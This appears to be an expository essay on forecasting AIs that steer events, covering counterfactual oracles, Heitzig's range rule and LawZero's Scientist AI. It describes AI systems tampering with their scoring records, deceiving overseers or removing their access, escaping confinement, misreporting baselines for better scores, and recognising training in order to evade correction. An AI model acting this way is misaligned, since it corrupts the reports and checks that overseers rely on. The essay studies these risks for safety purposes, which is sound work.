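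A system that minimises its total log loss does best if people stop using it, so it would have a reason to seize control only if it expected them to restart it. Minimising average loss removes the incentive to be switched off, but doesn't penalise being switched off either. It also gives the system a reason to avoid hard questions. If half its questions are fair coin tosses and half have a 99% chance of one outcome and a 1% chance of the other, its average log loss is 0.375. Dropping the coin tosses reduces this to 0.056 without changing any event in the world.

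A system able to act could also tamper with the record of what happened. If its score came from a database of election results, changing an entry would improve the score as much as changing the election, and would be far easier. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares this kind of behaviour to the dark room. For an AI agent, the dark room is a state of high reward, which it may reach by exploiting weaknesses in its design.

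Tampering might be a harmless alternative to controlling the world for a system that cared only about the current question. But a far-sighted system would have to account for the risk that people would notice the false entries and correct them. It would then have a reason to deceive those people or take away their access, even though it had no interest in making their lives predictable.

### How much influence a forecaster has

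A system must also be able to change events. Hardt and colleagues define a firm's *performative power* as

$$P = \sup_{f \in A}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\, d\big(z_i,\, z_i^{f}\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of people who use the firm's service, and $z_i$ is person $i$'s current data. This data would become $z_i^{f}$ if the firm took action $f$, such as releasing a new model, and $d$ measures the size of the change. The formula averages the expected change over all $n$ people and takes the largest value among the set $A$ of actions open to the firm. Performative power is the most that a firm could change people's behaviour, on average, with one decision.

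Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm that trains on existing data ends up with a loss at most $4L_zP$ above the lowest it could achieve by steering. Here $P$ measures how much the firm can change the data, and $L_z$ is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the data. For yes-or-no events scored by squared error, $L_z$ is 1, so a forecaster that could change one outcome in a hundred could gain at most 0.04 by steering. The true gain may be much smaller. In the earlier coin example, forecasts could change up to one toss in ten, so the limit is 0.4, but moving from the 70 per cent forecast to the score-maximising one gained only 0.011.

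Rivals reduce this power. If people choose at random among 100 similar forecasters, each forecaster has a hundredth of a monopolist's power. As the number of firms grows, the forecasts approach those that repeated retraining would produce. Two firms are enough to reduce each firm's power to zero in one model, where firms decide which applicants to accept and applicants go wherever they get the better deal. Neither firm can demand more than its rival without losing its applicants, or less without losing money.

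This protection fails if the firms collude, because their power then adds up to that of a monopolist. The same could happen without any agreement if many companies built their services on one AI model and it gave all their customers the same forecast. Hardt and colleagues also find that a monopolist has the most power when it can tailor its decisions to each person, as AI assistants routinely do. It has less power when people have a good alternative to its service.

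The set of available actions, $A$, matters at least as much as the number of rivals. An oracle can only choose what to announce, whereas an agent with money and access to other computers can change people's behavior in many other ways. Competition among forecasters limits the influence of their forecasts, but it doesn't prevent them from taking other actions, such as breaking into a voting machine.

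### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A forecast can also make itself wrong by influencing people. If a teacher warns a student about probably failing, the fright may make the student study enough to pass. The warning was useful, but anyone who compares it with the result will think the teacher is a poor judge, and the next student may ignore a similar warning.

Markets can respond in the same way to an investor everybody trusts. Suppose private equity funds, which invest in companies not traded on a stock exchange, can choose among ten companies with returns of 20, 18, 16 and so on down to 2 per cent. With enough money for all ten, the funds earn 11 per cent on average. If the trusted investor predicts poor returns and half the money leaves, the funds keep only the five best companies and earn 16 per cent. At first the forecast seems to come true, because investors who sell their stakes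 push the price down. Later the higher returns show that it was wrong, and the investor loses some of the reputation that made the forecast influential.

A capable predictor would foresee reactions like these and choose its announcement accordingly. The teacher could instead give a conditional forecast, that the student will pass with three hours of study a day and fail without it. But these reactions still limit steering, because when people act against what they hear, a confident forecast makes its own outcome less likely. The forecaster can then make events more certain only by announcing something it doesn't believe, which makes its forecasts less accurate. If the same reaction happens repeatedly, people may also learn to expect it, and the forecasts will then influence them less.

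### Steering as a business decision

Companies could steer people towards predictable behaviour even if their AI systems have no goals. Shmueli and Tafti point out that internet platforms sell predictions about their users to advertisers, insurers and others, and can charge more for accurate ones. The platforms also decide what their users see. Facebook had a service that predicted which customers would stay loyal to a brand, and the law professor Frank Pasquale worried that the company would have "a financial interest in making it true".

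A company that buys predictions may want to prevent the outcome that was predicted. Shmueli and Tafti describe a stress-reduction app whose maker buys predictions of which users are at high risk of mental illness, to help those users. The platform that supplies the predictions would look more accurate if the users did become ill. Shmueli and Tafti also warn that accuracy gained by nudging people may disappear when a customer uses the predictions, because the platform's tests measured how people behaved while it was nudging them. A buyer who saw only the test results could mistake the platform's influence over its users for skill at predicting them.

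## Changing the question to remove the incentive

Zero-sum scoring removes the reward for steering by changing how people grade forecasts. Designers can also remove that reward by changing the question. They can ask what would happen if nobody read the answer, or let people read the answer but take away the oracle's choice among self-fulfilling forecasts.

### Grading only the answers that nobody reads

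Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a *counterfactual oracle*, which answers as if nobody would read its answer. They worried mainly that an oracle would escape from the computer that confines it. They assumed that it would try to escape, and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. They proposed this procedure for each question:

1. The user asks about something that software can check later, such as a company's share price in three months.
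2. The oracle answers without knowing whether anyone will read the answer.
3. On most occasions, the software switches the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then shows the answer to the user.
4. On a small random share of occasions, the software hides the answer from everyone. It waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle with a proper score.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of answers that the software hides, $q_0$ the chance of the event when nobody reads a forecast, and $f(p)$ the chance after people read the forecast $p$. As before, $S(p, q)$ is the expected score of announcing $p$ when the true chance is $q$. An ordinary oracle expects $S(p, f(p))$, so it can gain by changing the true chance. A counterfactual oracle expects

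$$\varepsilon\, S(p, q_0) + (1-\varepsilon)\cdot 0.$$

Nobody reads the answers that are scored, so the AI's announcement has no effect on $q_0$. Its best announcement under a proper score is therefore $q_0$, which is 47.6 per cent in the earlier bank example.

| Announced chance of a run | Expected log score if people read the answer | Expected log score if the answer stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
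| 10% | −0.325 | −1.151 |
| 47.6% | −0.689 | −0.692 |
| 97.3% | −0.252 | −1.906 |

The alarming forecast of 97.3 per cent has the best score of the three when people read it and the worst when they don't. The size of $\varepsilon$ doesn't affect which announcement is best, because it multiplies every score in the last column equally.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. After a public forecast, a company earned 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. Its public forecasts still had errors, because a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6.

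The LessWrong post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* contrasts this design with training on old records, which go out of date and which the oracle may be able to tell apart from live questions. In the counterfactual design, the software randomly selects questions for training only after the oracle has answered, so the oracle can't behave one way in training and another in use. In the comments, Alex Turner objected that the grading system is a physical object that a capable oracle might tamper with. A program that only compares two stored numbers offers less to exploit than a human judge, but the design still depends on that program being secure.

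The design also depends on the oracle being myopic. A far-sighted oracle could use the answers people read to make later events easier to predict, and hiding only a few answers would not remove its incentive to do so. In the earlier example with 100 forecasts, a misreport lowered the oracle's score by 0.5 nats and raised its score on each later forecast by 0.368 nats. If the software grades one answer in a hundred, the expected loss falls to 0.005 nats and the expected gain to about 0.0036 nats per later forecast, so the gain still exceeds the loss after two later forecasts.

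### What it costs to hide answers

The oracle learns only from the answers people don't see, so it learns slowly. If the software hides one answer in a hundred, 10,000 questions provide 100 training examples. A question about events ten years away takes ten years to grade. A hidden answer also can't be graded unless someone observes the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is hidden.

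Medical researchers have estimated the drawbacks of a similar scheme, although they wanted to keep forecasts accurate, not to prevent steering. Doctors can use a risk score called ASPRE to decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. The aspirin lowers the risk of the women with high scores, so a new version of the score trained on their outcomes would underestimate their risk without aspirin. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes giving no score to a randomly chosen group and training the next version on that group alone.

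Using partly synthetic data, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimate that the best size for this group is 10,271 women, or 2.6 per cent, in a population with about 400,000 pregnancies in five years. Doctors would decide which of these women to treat without using the score, so more of them would develop pre-eclampsia, but a much smaller group would make the next score less accurate for everyone else. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, the total harm can grow as slowly as the population to the power of two thirds. At that rate, eight times as many patients would mean about four times the harm. If doctors kept the old score or retrained it on treated patients, the harm would grow at least in proportion to the population.

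*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) describes a conflict in such schemes: withholding a patient's score usually risks the most harm when inaccurate scores would also be most harmful to other patients. Relying on volunteers could bias the sample, while withholding scores without consent could damage trust in the health system. A powerful oracle would create the same conflict, because people would be least willing to go without its answers to the most important questions.

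### When hidden forecasts influence events anyway

People who need an answer will be tempted to ask again when the software hides it. If they do, the hidden answer is graded against what happens after people have read a forecast. Take the company that earns 6 without a forecast and $4.2 + 0.6x$ after a public forecast of $x$. If users always ask again and read the second answer, training moves the forecast from 6 to 10.5, the self-fulfilling value. If they ask again half the time, the forecast settles at about 7.3.

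Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a second oracle the same question after the software has hidden the first answer. The ban would be hard to enforce because, as Rubi and Johannes point out, users could rephrase the question or split it into parts. Users could also learn much of a hidden answer without trying to get around the ban. For example, they could infer a good deal about a supplier's main customer from a forecast of the supplier's sales.

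Rubi and Johannes also describe how two counterfactual oracles could undo each other's protection. Suppose OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. When one company hides its oracle's answer, traders can still read the other's, so each oracle learns to predict prices that a forecast has already influenced. In the company example above, a first forecast of 6 leads the other oracle to forecast 7.8, which leads the first to forecast 8.9, and the forecasts keep rising towards 10.5.

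Neither oracle gains by steering in this case, since nobody reads the answers on which it is graded. The pair reaches a self-fulfilling forecast as repeated retraining does, without favouring forecasts that make events predictable. People could wrongly trust the answers as unaffected by any forecast. If each company independently hid one answer in a hundred, both answers would be hidden only once in 10,000 questions. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that the companies could use the same random numbers, so that they always hid their answers together. This works only if every company with an influential oracle takes part.

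One could instead ask the oracle what would happen if no oracle existed. Rubi and Johannes reply that people in that world would want to build one, and that a world in which nobody could build one might be too different from ours to be informative. Forecasts of that world's AI safety research might still be useful, but forecasts of its policies for delaying advanced AI would not. An oracle also can't be trained on such questions, because no real event takes place in a world where oracles are impossible.

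*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes having the oracle make predictions about an imagined world in which its answers are hidden, so that people can read all its answers in the real one. But nobody can check predictions about the imagined world. Rubi and Johannes warn that where such checks are impossible, training may favour imagined worlds that are easier to predict. This preference for predictability would distort the forecasts without affecting events.

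### An answer about a world the reader is not in

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Jobst Heitzig objects that a perfectly accurate counterfactual answer may still not tell readers what they want to know. Heitzig was responding to a suggestion that people ask oracles only counterfactual questions, which the paper attributes partly to Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*. The answers describe what would happen if nobody read them, and that condition is false once someone does. In Heitzig's example, a start-up has a 40 per cent chance of success if the oracle says nothing, but a 31 per cent chance if the founder and her investors read a forecast of 40 per cent.

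For some decisions, though, the counterfactual answer is the useful one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give the example of a patient whose risk is 50 per cent without treatment and 10 per cent with it. If doctors treat patients in proportion to their forecast risk, a self-fulfilling forecast might settle at about 30 per cent, and the patient would get milder treatment than the untreated risk calls for. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes a similar point about warnings, which people hope someone will act on and so prove false. Heitzig's objection matters most to readers who want to know how things will turn out, such as a founder deciding whether to leave her job.

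Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. This makes it hard for the oracle to persuade anyone to release it, but does not prevent steering. An oracle that can answer only "rise" or "fall" can still move a share price. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend the design for questions whose best answer doesn't depend on whether people hear it.

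### Letting a rule choose the answer

Heitzig also lets people read every answer, because they consult an oracle in order to act on its answers. Heitzig has the oracle report a set of probabilities, under a rule that people fix in advance, so that it can't choose among the self-fulfilling forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 per cent for the start-up. The Scientist AI design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* could use such a rule to decide what to release, though it releases one forecast rather than a set.

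A rule to report the smallest set that contains whatever chance results from announcing it would still leave someone to choose the set, because there is no smallest one. The set containing only 10 per cent and the set containing only 90 per cent both meet the condition, and neither contains the other.

Heitzig's rule is stricter. Readers may act on part of an answer and ignore the rest, so the set $C$ must consist of exactly the chances that could result from acting on some part of it:

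$$C = \{\, f(C') : C' \subseteq C \,\}.$$

Here $C'$ is any subset of $C$, including $C$ itself and the empty set, and $f(C')$ is the chance of success if people act on $C'$. The empty set represents giving no answer, so $f(\emptyset)$ is the baseline of 40 per cent.

A smallest set that satisfies this rule always exists. We can build it by starting with the empty set and repeatedly adding every chance that could result from acting on some part of the current set. The first step adds the baseline, and the next adds the chance that results when people hear the baseline. A larger set includes all the parts of a smaller one, so each step keeps everything from the step before. The set cannot grow beyond the range from 0 to 1, so it must stop growing, although this may take infinitely many steps. It then satisfies the rule, and it is the smallest set that does because any such set must contain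 everything added at each step.

The Knaster–Tarski theorem proves this for any procedure in which starting from a larger set never produces a smaller result. Unlike the 1954 theorem about public forecasts, it does not require people's reactions to be continuous, and it identifies a single set.

That set can be awkward to report. In Heitzig's calculation for the start-up, it contains everything from 10 to about 26 per cent and a scattering of separate values up to 40. Heitzig therefore also considers answers that must be unbroken ranges. These take a simple form if three conditions hold:

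- Small changes in a forecast never make the outcome jump.
- A higher forecast never lowers the chance of success.
- The reaction to a range lies between the lowest and highest reactions to the single values in it.

Suppose people react to a range as they would to its midpoint. This assumption satisfies the third condition. With Heitzig's formula for reactions to single forecasts, the range then grows as follows.

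| Forecast that people hear | Chance of success afterwards | Range so far |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% only |
| 40% | 31% | 31–40% |
| 31% | 23% | 23–40% |
| 23% | 17% | 17–40% |
| 17% | 14% | 14–40% |
| After many more steps | 10% | 10–40% |

These are the forecasts the oracle would give if asked repeatedly, so the range runs from the baseline of 40 per cent down to the self-fulfilling forecast of 10 per cent, where they settle. They never reach 80 or 90 per cent because every forecast between 10 and 80 per cent leads to a chance lower than the forecast. When the oracle announces a range of 10 to 40 per cent, readers react to the midpoint of 25 per cent, and the start-up's chance becomes 18 per cent, still within the range. If forecasts had no effect on the start-up, the range would be a single number.

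### What the range leaves open

An investor who would back the start-up at any chance above 20 per cent learns little from a range of 10 to 40. Part of the range is also irrelevant to anyone who reads it, because even if everyone acted on the top figure of 40 per cent, the chance of success would be only 31. The range extends to 40 because it has to include the baseline, which describes a world where nobody reads the answer. Heitzig criticised counterfactual oracles for describing that same world.

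The people who write the rule still affect events by choosing which version to use. Heitzig's wider version, which includes every self-fulfilling forecast, gives a range of 10 to 90 per cent. If readers again react to the midpoint, the start-up's chance of success is 42 per cent under this rule and 18 per cent under the narrower one. Each range contains the chance of success that results from announcing it, so accuracy does not settle which rule to use.

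Readers can also choose which figure in the range to act on. Under the wider rule, the start-up has a 90 per cent chance if everyone acts on the top figure and a 10 per cent chance if everyone acts on the bottom one. Leaving this choice to people is better than leaving it to an oracle with unknown aims, but the people affected may not have an equal say. For example, a newspaper that printed only one end of the range would in effect choose for its readers.

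The larger problem is that the rule relies on estimates of how people would react to answers they never hear. Small errors in these estimates can greatly change the range. With a baseline of 79 per cent, the start-up's range would be 10 to 79, but with a baseline of 81 it would be 81 to 90. Heitzig proposes that a neural network estimate the reactions and a separate search program work out the range. Trainers would grade the network only on its estimate for the answer people actually heard, and would keep the program's choice of range from influencing the training.

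This works for a network that simply reports its estimates. But a network that chose its estimates for their expected score could misreport the baseline, just as a predictor can misreport what would follow from an action the user won't take. Suppose it gave the baseline as 81 per cent. The program would announce a range of 81 to 90 per cent, readers would react to the midpoint, and the start-up's chance would be 86 per cent. The network could forecast that accurately, with an expected log loss of 0.406, compared with 0.479 if it had reported the true baseline. The outcome would not expose the false baseline, because it doesn't show what would have happened without an answer.

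Experiments could catch some lies of this kind. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes assigning predictions to cases at random while collecting data, before anyone deploys a model, and testing whether the outcomes differ. Hiding a few answers, as Armstrong and O'Rourke do, would check the baseline directly and give the network an incentive to estimate it honestly. Both methods need many similar cases, so they could show how start-ups in general respond to forecasts, but not how this founder and her investors would respond to an answer they never heard.

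## Training a predictor without feedback from its effects

Counterfactual oracles and Heitzig's ranges change the questions people ask a predictor. Scientist AI is the most developed attempt to change how people train one. It comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-part system in which one part generates theories that explain the data and the other uses them to answer questions with probabilities. People could use the system for research, or as a guardrail that checks the actions other AI systems propose. To keep its forecasts from swaying events such as elections, the paper suggests asking the system about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect. A second copy could also withhold any forecast whose influence would break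 ethical guidelines.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* develops the proposal mathematically and relies less on imagined worlds. The paper acknowledges that choosing model versions by their accuracy after release would create pressure to steer the world. Its main remedy is to keep information about that accuracy out of training.

### A target that past data determine

The predictor takes a statement such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns the probability that it is true. Training aims at the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that results from giving each theory an initial probability, called its *prior*, and revising it in light of the data. Suppose two theories about a coin are equally likely at first, and one gives heads a 70 per cent chance while the other gives it 50 per cent. After seven heads in ten tosses, the first theory has a posterior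 probability of 69 per cent, and the chance of heads on the next toss is 64 per cent. This calculation does not depend on what happens after someone announces the prediction.

Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for theories about the whole world. Comparing two theories is much easier, because it only requires multiplying each one's prior by the probability it gave to the data. Bengio and colleagues describe training methods that need only these relative values and approach a single correct answer as computing power grows. They contrast these methods with ordinary language models, which in some experiments have become more deceptive with more training.

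A predictor of this kind would also have no drive to learn more. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit the past equally well, the predictor averages their forecasts instead of looking for an experiment to decide between them.

### What training must leave out

The researchers call their central requirement *consequence-invariant training*. In practice, it restricts developers in three ways:

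- They fix the dataset before a training run begins, and nothing that happens because of the new predictor's answers enters it.
- They grade the predictor only on how well its probabilities match the posterior.
- They choose among saved versions of the predictor by using the fixed dataset, never by comparing how accurate the versions proved after release.

The requirement covers predicted and hoped-for consequences as well as actual ones. Even a well-meant bonus for forecasts that save banks would violate it. Together, these restrictions allow only training on old records, which never rewards steering, and exclude the outer loops that can reward it.

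The researchers also state the requirement as a symmetry. Let $\sigma$ be a relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, and let $\sigma Q$ be the predictor that results from applying this relabelling to the questions that $Q$ answers. A training objective $J$ is consequence-invariant if

$$J(Q) = J(\sigma Q)$$

for every such relabelling. An objective that favoured one of two equally likely futures would fail this test, because swapping the futures would change the grade.

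In one example, a marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right each turn. The predictor announces the chance of a step to the right, and any announcement from 25 to 75 per cent becomes the actual chance. A predictor could steer the marker towards +5 by announcing 75 per cent whenever the marker is to the left of +5 and 25 per cent whenever it is to the right. Swapping left and right is one of the permitted relabellings, so a consequence-invariant predictor that announces 75 per cent at +3 must announce 25 per cent at −3. The steering predictor announces 75 per cent at both, so it is not consequence-invariant.

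The researchers point out that this symmetry does not prevent herding towards 0, because herding treats both sides alike. For the same reason, it also allows steering towards predictability. Suppose a predictor announced 75 per cent everywhere to the right of 0 and 25 per cent everywhere to the left. Its forecasts would be mirror images, and away from 0 its expected log loss would be 0.562 per step, compared with 0.693 for a predictor that always announced 50 per cent. A reward for accuracy after release would also treat left and right alike, so it would pass the mirror test even though the requirement in words forbids it.

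Other relabellings might catch such a reward, and the researchers say the relationship between the two versions of the requirement needs further study. For now, the restrictions on developers protect against seeking predictability more clearly than the mathematics does.

### Recording who said what

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to continue text that people wrote for their own purposes, such as persuading or deceiving others. LawZero's researchers worry that a model that learns to imitate this text may also pick up human aims, including self-preservation. They therefore propose converting the text into records of who said what before training.

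For example, the Flat Earth Society's website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The dataset would record as true that the society made this claim in 2025, but would leave open whether the Earth is accelerating upwards. Only direct measurements, computed results and proven statements would enter the dataset as facts. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that if flat-earth claims flooded the web, an ordinary model would learn to repeat them, while this predictor would learn more about the people who make them.

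Whenever a record reports a claim, the predictor must also estimate whether the claim is true. If laboratories in several countries report that a compound has some property, the simplest explanation may be that the compound really has it. One fact can explain many reports, so the researchers expect the predictor to learn about the world behind the text. They treat this as an assumption that needs testing. One test would compare the predictor's answers about "X" with its answers about "someone said X". Another would check whether its answers stay the same when the question is paraphrased or translated.

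This method removes one reason for a predictor to imitate people, but the predictor could still do so. Fornasiere and colleagues note that a good predictor could give ordinary next-word probabilities if someone asked how likely each continuation was. A user could then ask what a ruthless strategist would write and receive a faithful imitation. The researchers would let the public ask only factual questions and bar questions about what agents would do.

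### Predicting the effects of an answer

The predictor still has to model how its own answers would affect events. It does this by treating an answer as an *intervention*, something set from outside, rather than as evidence. If a well-informed newspaper announces a 90 per cent chance of a bank run, the announcement is evidence that the bank was already in trouble. When the predictor treats the same announcement as an intervention, it holds the bank's past fixed and considers only what would follow.

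In the earlier bank example, an accurate predictor would report the chance of a run after each possible announcement, including that announcements of 10, 60 and 90 per cent come true. It can report this without preferring any announcement, and training sends no signal back through the announcements.

Such estimates are as hard to check as the ones behind Heitzig's ranges, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating these questions accurately is an open problem. The 2026 paper suggests staging small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. The predictor would then learn how people react to forecasts in general, but how they react to a forecast about a game may be poor evidence of how they would react to a forecast of a bank run.

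### Choosing what to announce

A separate program, the *scaffold*, decides which answer to release, and it must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. If the designers list a bank run as a harm, the scaffold can choose the self-fulfilling forecast of 10 per cent. Fornasiere and colleagues instead suggest picking the forecast that commits least about the future. If that means the least certain one, the scaffold would announce 60 per cent. This is the opposite of what a system seeking predictability would choose, but it makes a run six times as likely as the safest forecast does.

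In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig observes that the choice among self-fulfilling forecasts has only moved from the predictor to the scaffold. He proposes the rule for calculating ranges as a way to make that choice without discretion. Moving the choice still helps, because people can read the scaffold's criteria but not a neural network's. But someone has to write those criteria, and in this example they largely determine whether the bank survives.

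If no forecast would be self-fulfilling, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest. In the earlier intensive care example, that forecast is 70 per cent, just too low to trigger the extra care. The patients would go without it, as they would under a system that maximised its score, so choosing forecasts only for consistency can do the same damage as a predictor that steers outcomes.

The scaffold also has a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of a listed harm compared with giving no answer. It measures the increase in *log-odds*, which for a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. If the chance of a bank run is 47.6 per cent when depositors hear nothing and 90 per cent when they hear a forecast of 90 per cent, releasing the forecast raises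 the log-odds by 2.29. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the same check stops the system from telling a user whether a recipe for a deadly toxin would work.

The guardrail offers little protection when giving no forecast is dangerous. If the intensive care staff give no extra care without a forecast, announcing a forecast of 70 per cent causes no more deaths than saying nothing, so the guardrail allows it. The researchers acknowledge that such situations need separate analysis.

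### The chance of training a dangerous predictor

A perfectly trained predictor would match the posterior, but real training stops earlier and might produce one that underestimates harm. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of this. It calls a predictor *dangerous* if releasing its answers through the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. At every step of training,

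$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The researchers define the two factors by grouping predictors into bands with similar losses. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share of any band. If no band starts with more than one dangerous predictor in a million, and training multiplies that share by at most 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000.

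The proof is that, within each band, the dangerous share during training is at most $C_{\text{bad}}$ times its starting value, which is at most $R_{\text{shell}}$. The same limit therefore holds for the average over all bands.

The researchers prove the inequality on the assumption that a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists. They argue, but do not prove, that the two factors are small, and say neither can be computed directly in practice. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The theorem does not establish this, because it gives the same limit for accurate and inaccurate predictors.

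The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires it to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them. If one predictor in a hundred would make any given error, independently of the others, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. This calculation is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But errors in a neural network often have a common cause. If one predictor in a hundred had learned a single falsehood that produced all 10,000 errors, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, the share would be 1 per cent.

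An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument, treating a predictor's errors as a direction in a space of $d$ dimensions, of which $m$ matter for the harm. If every direction is equally likely, the harmful dimensions account for an average share $m/d$ of the squared error, and the chance of a much larger share shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows. With 1,000 dimensions, of which 10 are harmful, the chance that those 10 account for at least a tenth of the squared error is below $10^{-31}$. The researchers warn that the estimate can break down if harmful errors lie in directions that training barely penalises.

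They argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ should be small because training contains no signal about which predictors would cause harm, so it could favour dangerous ones only by accident, for example if they were easier to reach from a random start. People could test this by searching for dangerous predictors within a narrow band of loss. The search could refute the claim that they are rare by finding many, but it could not prove the claim. Measuring $R_{\text{shell}}$ is especially hard in the bands that matter most, because a random network almost never predicts as well as a trained one.

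Even a perfect predictor needs a further assumption, because answers that are harmless individually can be dangerous together. If the guardrail's threshold is 0.1 and 50 answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by just under that amount, the chance of disaster could rise from 1 per cent to almost 60 per cent. The researchers say that designers must check or assume that a sequence of permitted answers stays within the overall limit. The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimates, so it does not cover hazards that the past data do not reveal.

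### Hidden planners

An inner optimiser might arise in the predictor even if nothing rewards steering. The researchers reply that such an optimiser would have to underestimate harm consistently across many answers, and that such patterns are rare at every level of loss. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. For difficult questions, a component called the *explainer* writes intermediate statements, and the predictor assigns each one a probability. An optimiser would have to reveal its plan in these statements or give inconsistent probabilities, which training penalises.

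Scientist AI's training would guard against an optimiser that steers the world better than ordinary pretraining does. Ordinary pretraining uses finished text, which predictions can't change, so an optimiser that steers only when steering would work makes no errors for training to correct. Scientist AI would also be trained on questions about interventions and future harms, which the optimiser would have to answer honestly. The optimiser could still escape correction if it could tell training questions from real ones, for instance by the events they mention. The researchers concede that a network may also contain knowledge it cannot put into words, which the explainer would never reveal.

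Experiments listed by LawZero suggest another way a model might recognise training. Researchers switched off some of the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, or added random noise to it, while the models read one sentence. The models could identify the affected sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network during training, as Hudson did with dropout, so a model that notices this might infer that it is being trained. The experiments do not show that any model behaves differently as a result.

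### Later versions, other predictors and agents

One predictor's answers will affect the data used to train the next. The researchers allow this as long as the effects enter the new dataset as ordinary records. Successive versions are then a case of repeated retraining, which can lead to self-fulfilling forecasts without rewarding predictable outcomes. But developers must also avoid choosing future predictors by how well earlier ones performed after release. This may be the hardest restriction to keep, because an organisation whose forecasts had failed in public would want to know which of its designs had performed best.

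The guarantee covers one predictor, and the researchers leave interactions among several to future work. If two newspapers consult separate predictors about the same bank, each predictor's forecast may come true only if the other newspaper announces what that predictor expected. Each guardrail could also approve a small increase in risk without counting the increase the other approved.

Companies mostly want agents that carry out tasks, and Bengio now proposes building these from the predictor too. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin recorded in April 2026, he said the predictor could estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal while meeting a safety goal, and actions could be chosen accordingly. He expects a modified form of training to give such an agent the same kind of guarantee. The published theorem does not cover this, and LawZero describes agents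 as current research. Such an agent would deliberately steer events towards whatever goal its users set. If they asked it to maximise the accuracy of its forecasts, it would regain the incentive that its predictor's training had removed.

### Critics and evidence

According to Wiblin, critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory. They also argue that it may arrive too late to matter, because the leading models are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, while a model on the scale of the leading ones would cost billions. The safety argument requires training on the converted records from the start, so LawZero cannot save money by adapting an existing language model.

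Wiblin also questioned Bengio's suggestion that Scientist AI might be more capable than current systems, because companies would then have good reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that companies did not yet understand the idea, partly because the mathematics was unpublished, and that fierce competition kept them focused on small improvements to their existing methods. The mathematics has been public since July 2026.

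LawZero's list of publications in late November 2026 included no results from a trained Scientist AI predictor, and the 2026 paper reports no experiments. So there is no published evidence yet that the design predicts as well as an ordinary language model or steers less. The researchers suggest a cheaper first test, which is to train an existing language model further on the converted records and compare its safety and reasoning with those of standard models. The theorem would not apply to the resulting model, but the comparison could show whether recording who said what makes a model less likely to imitate human aims.
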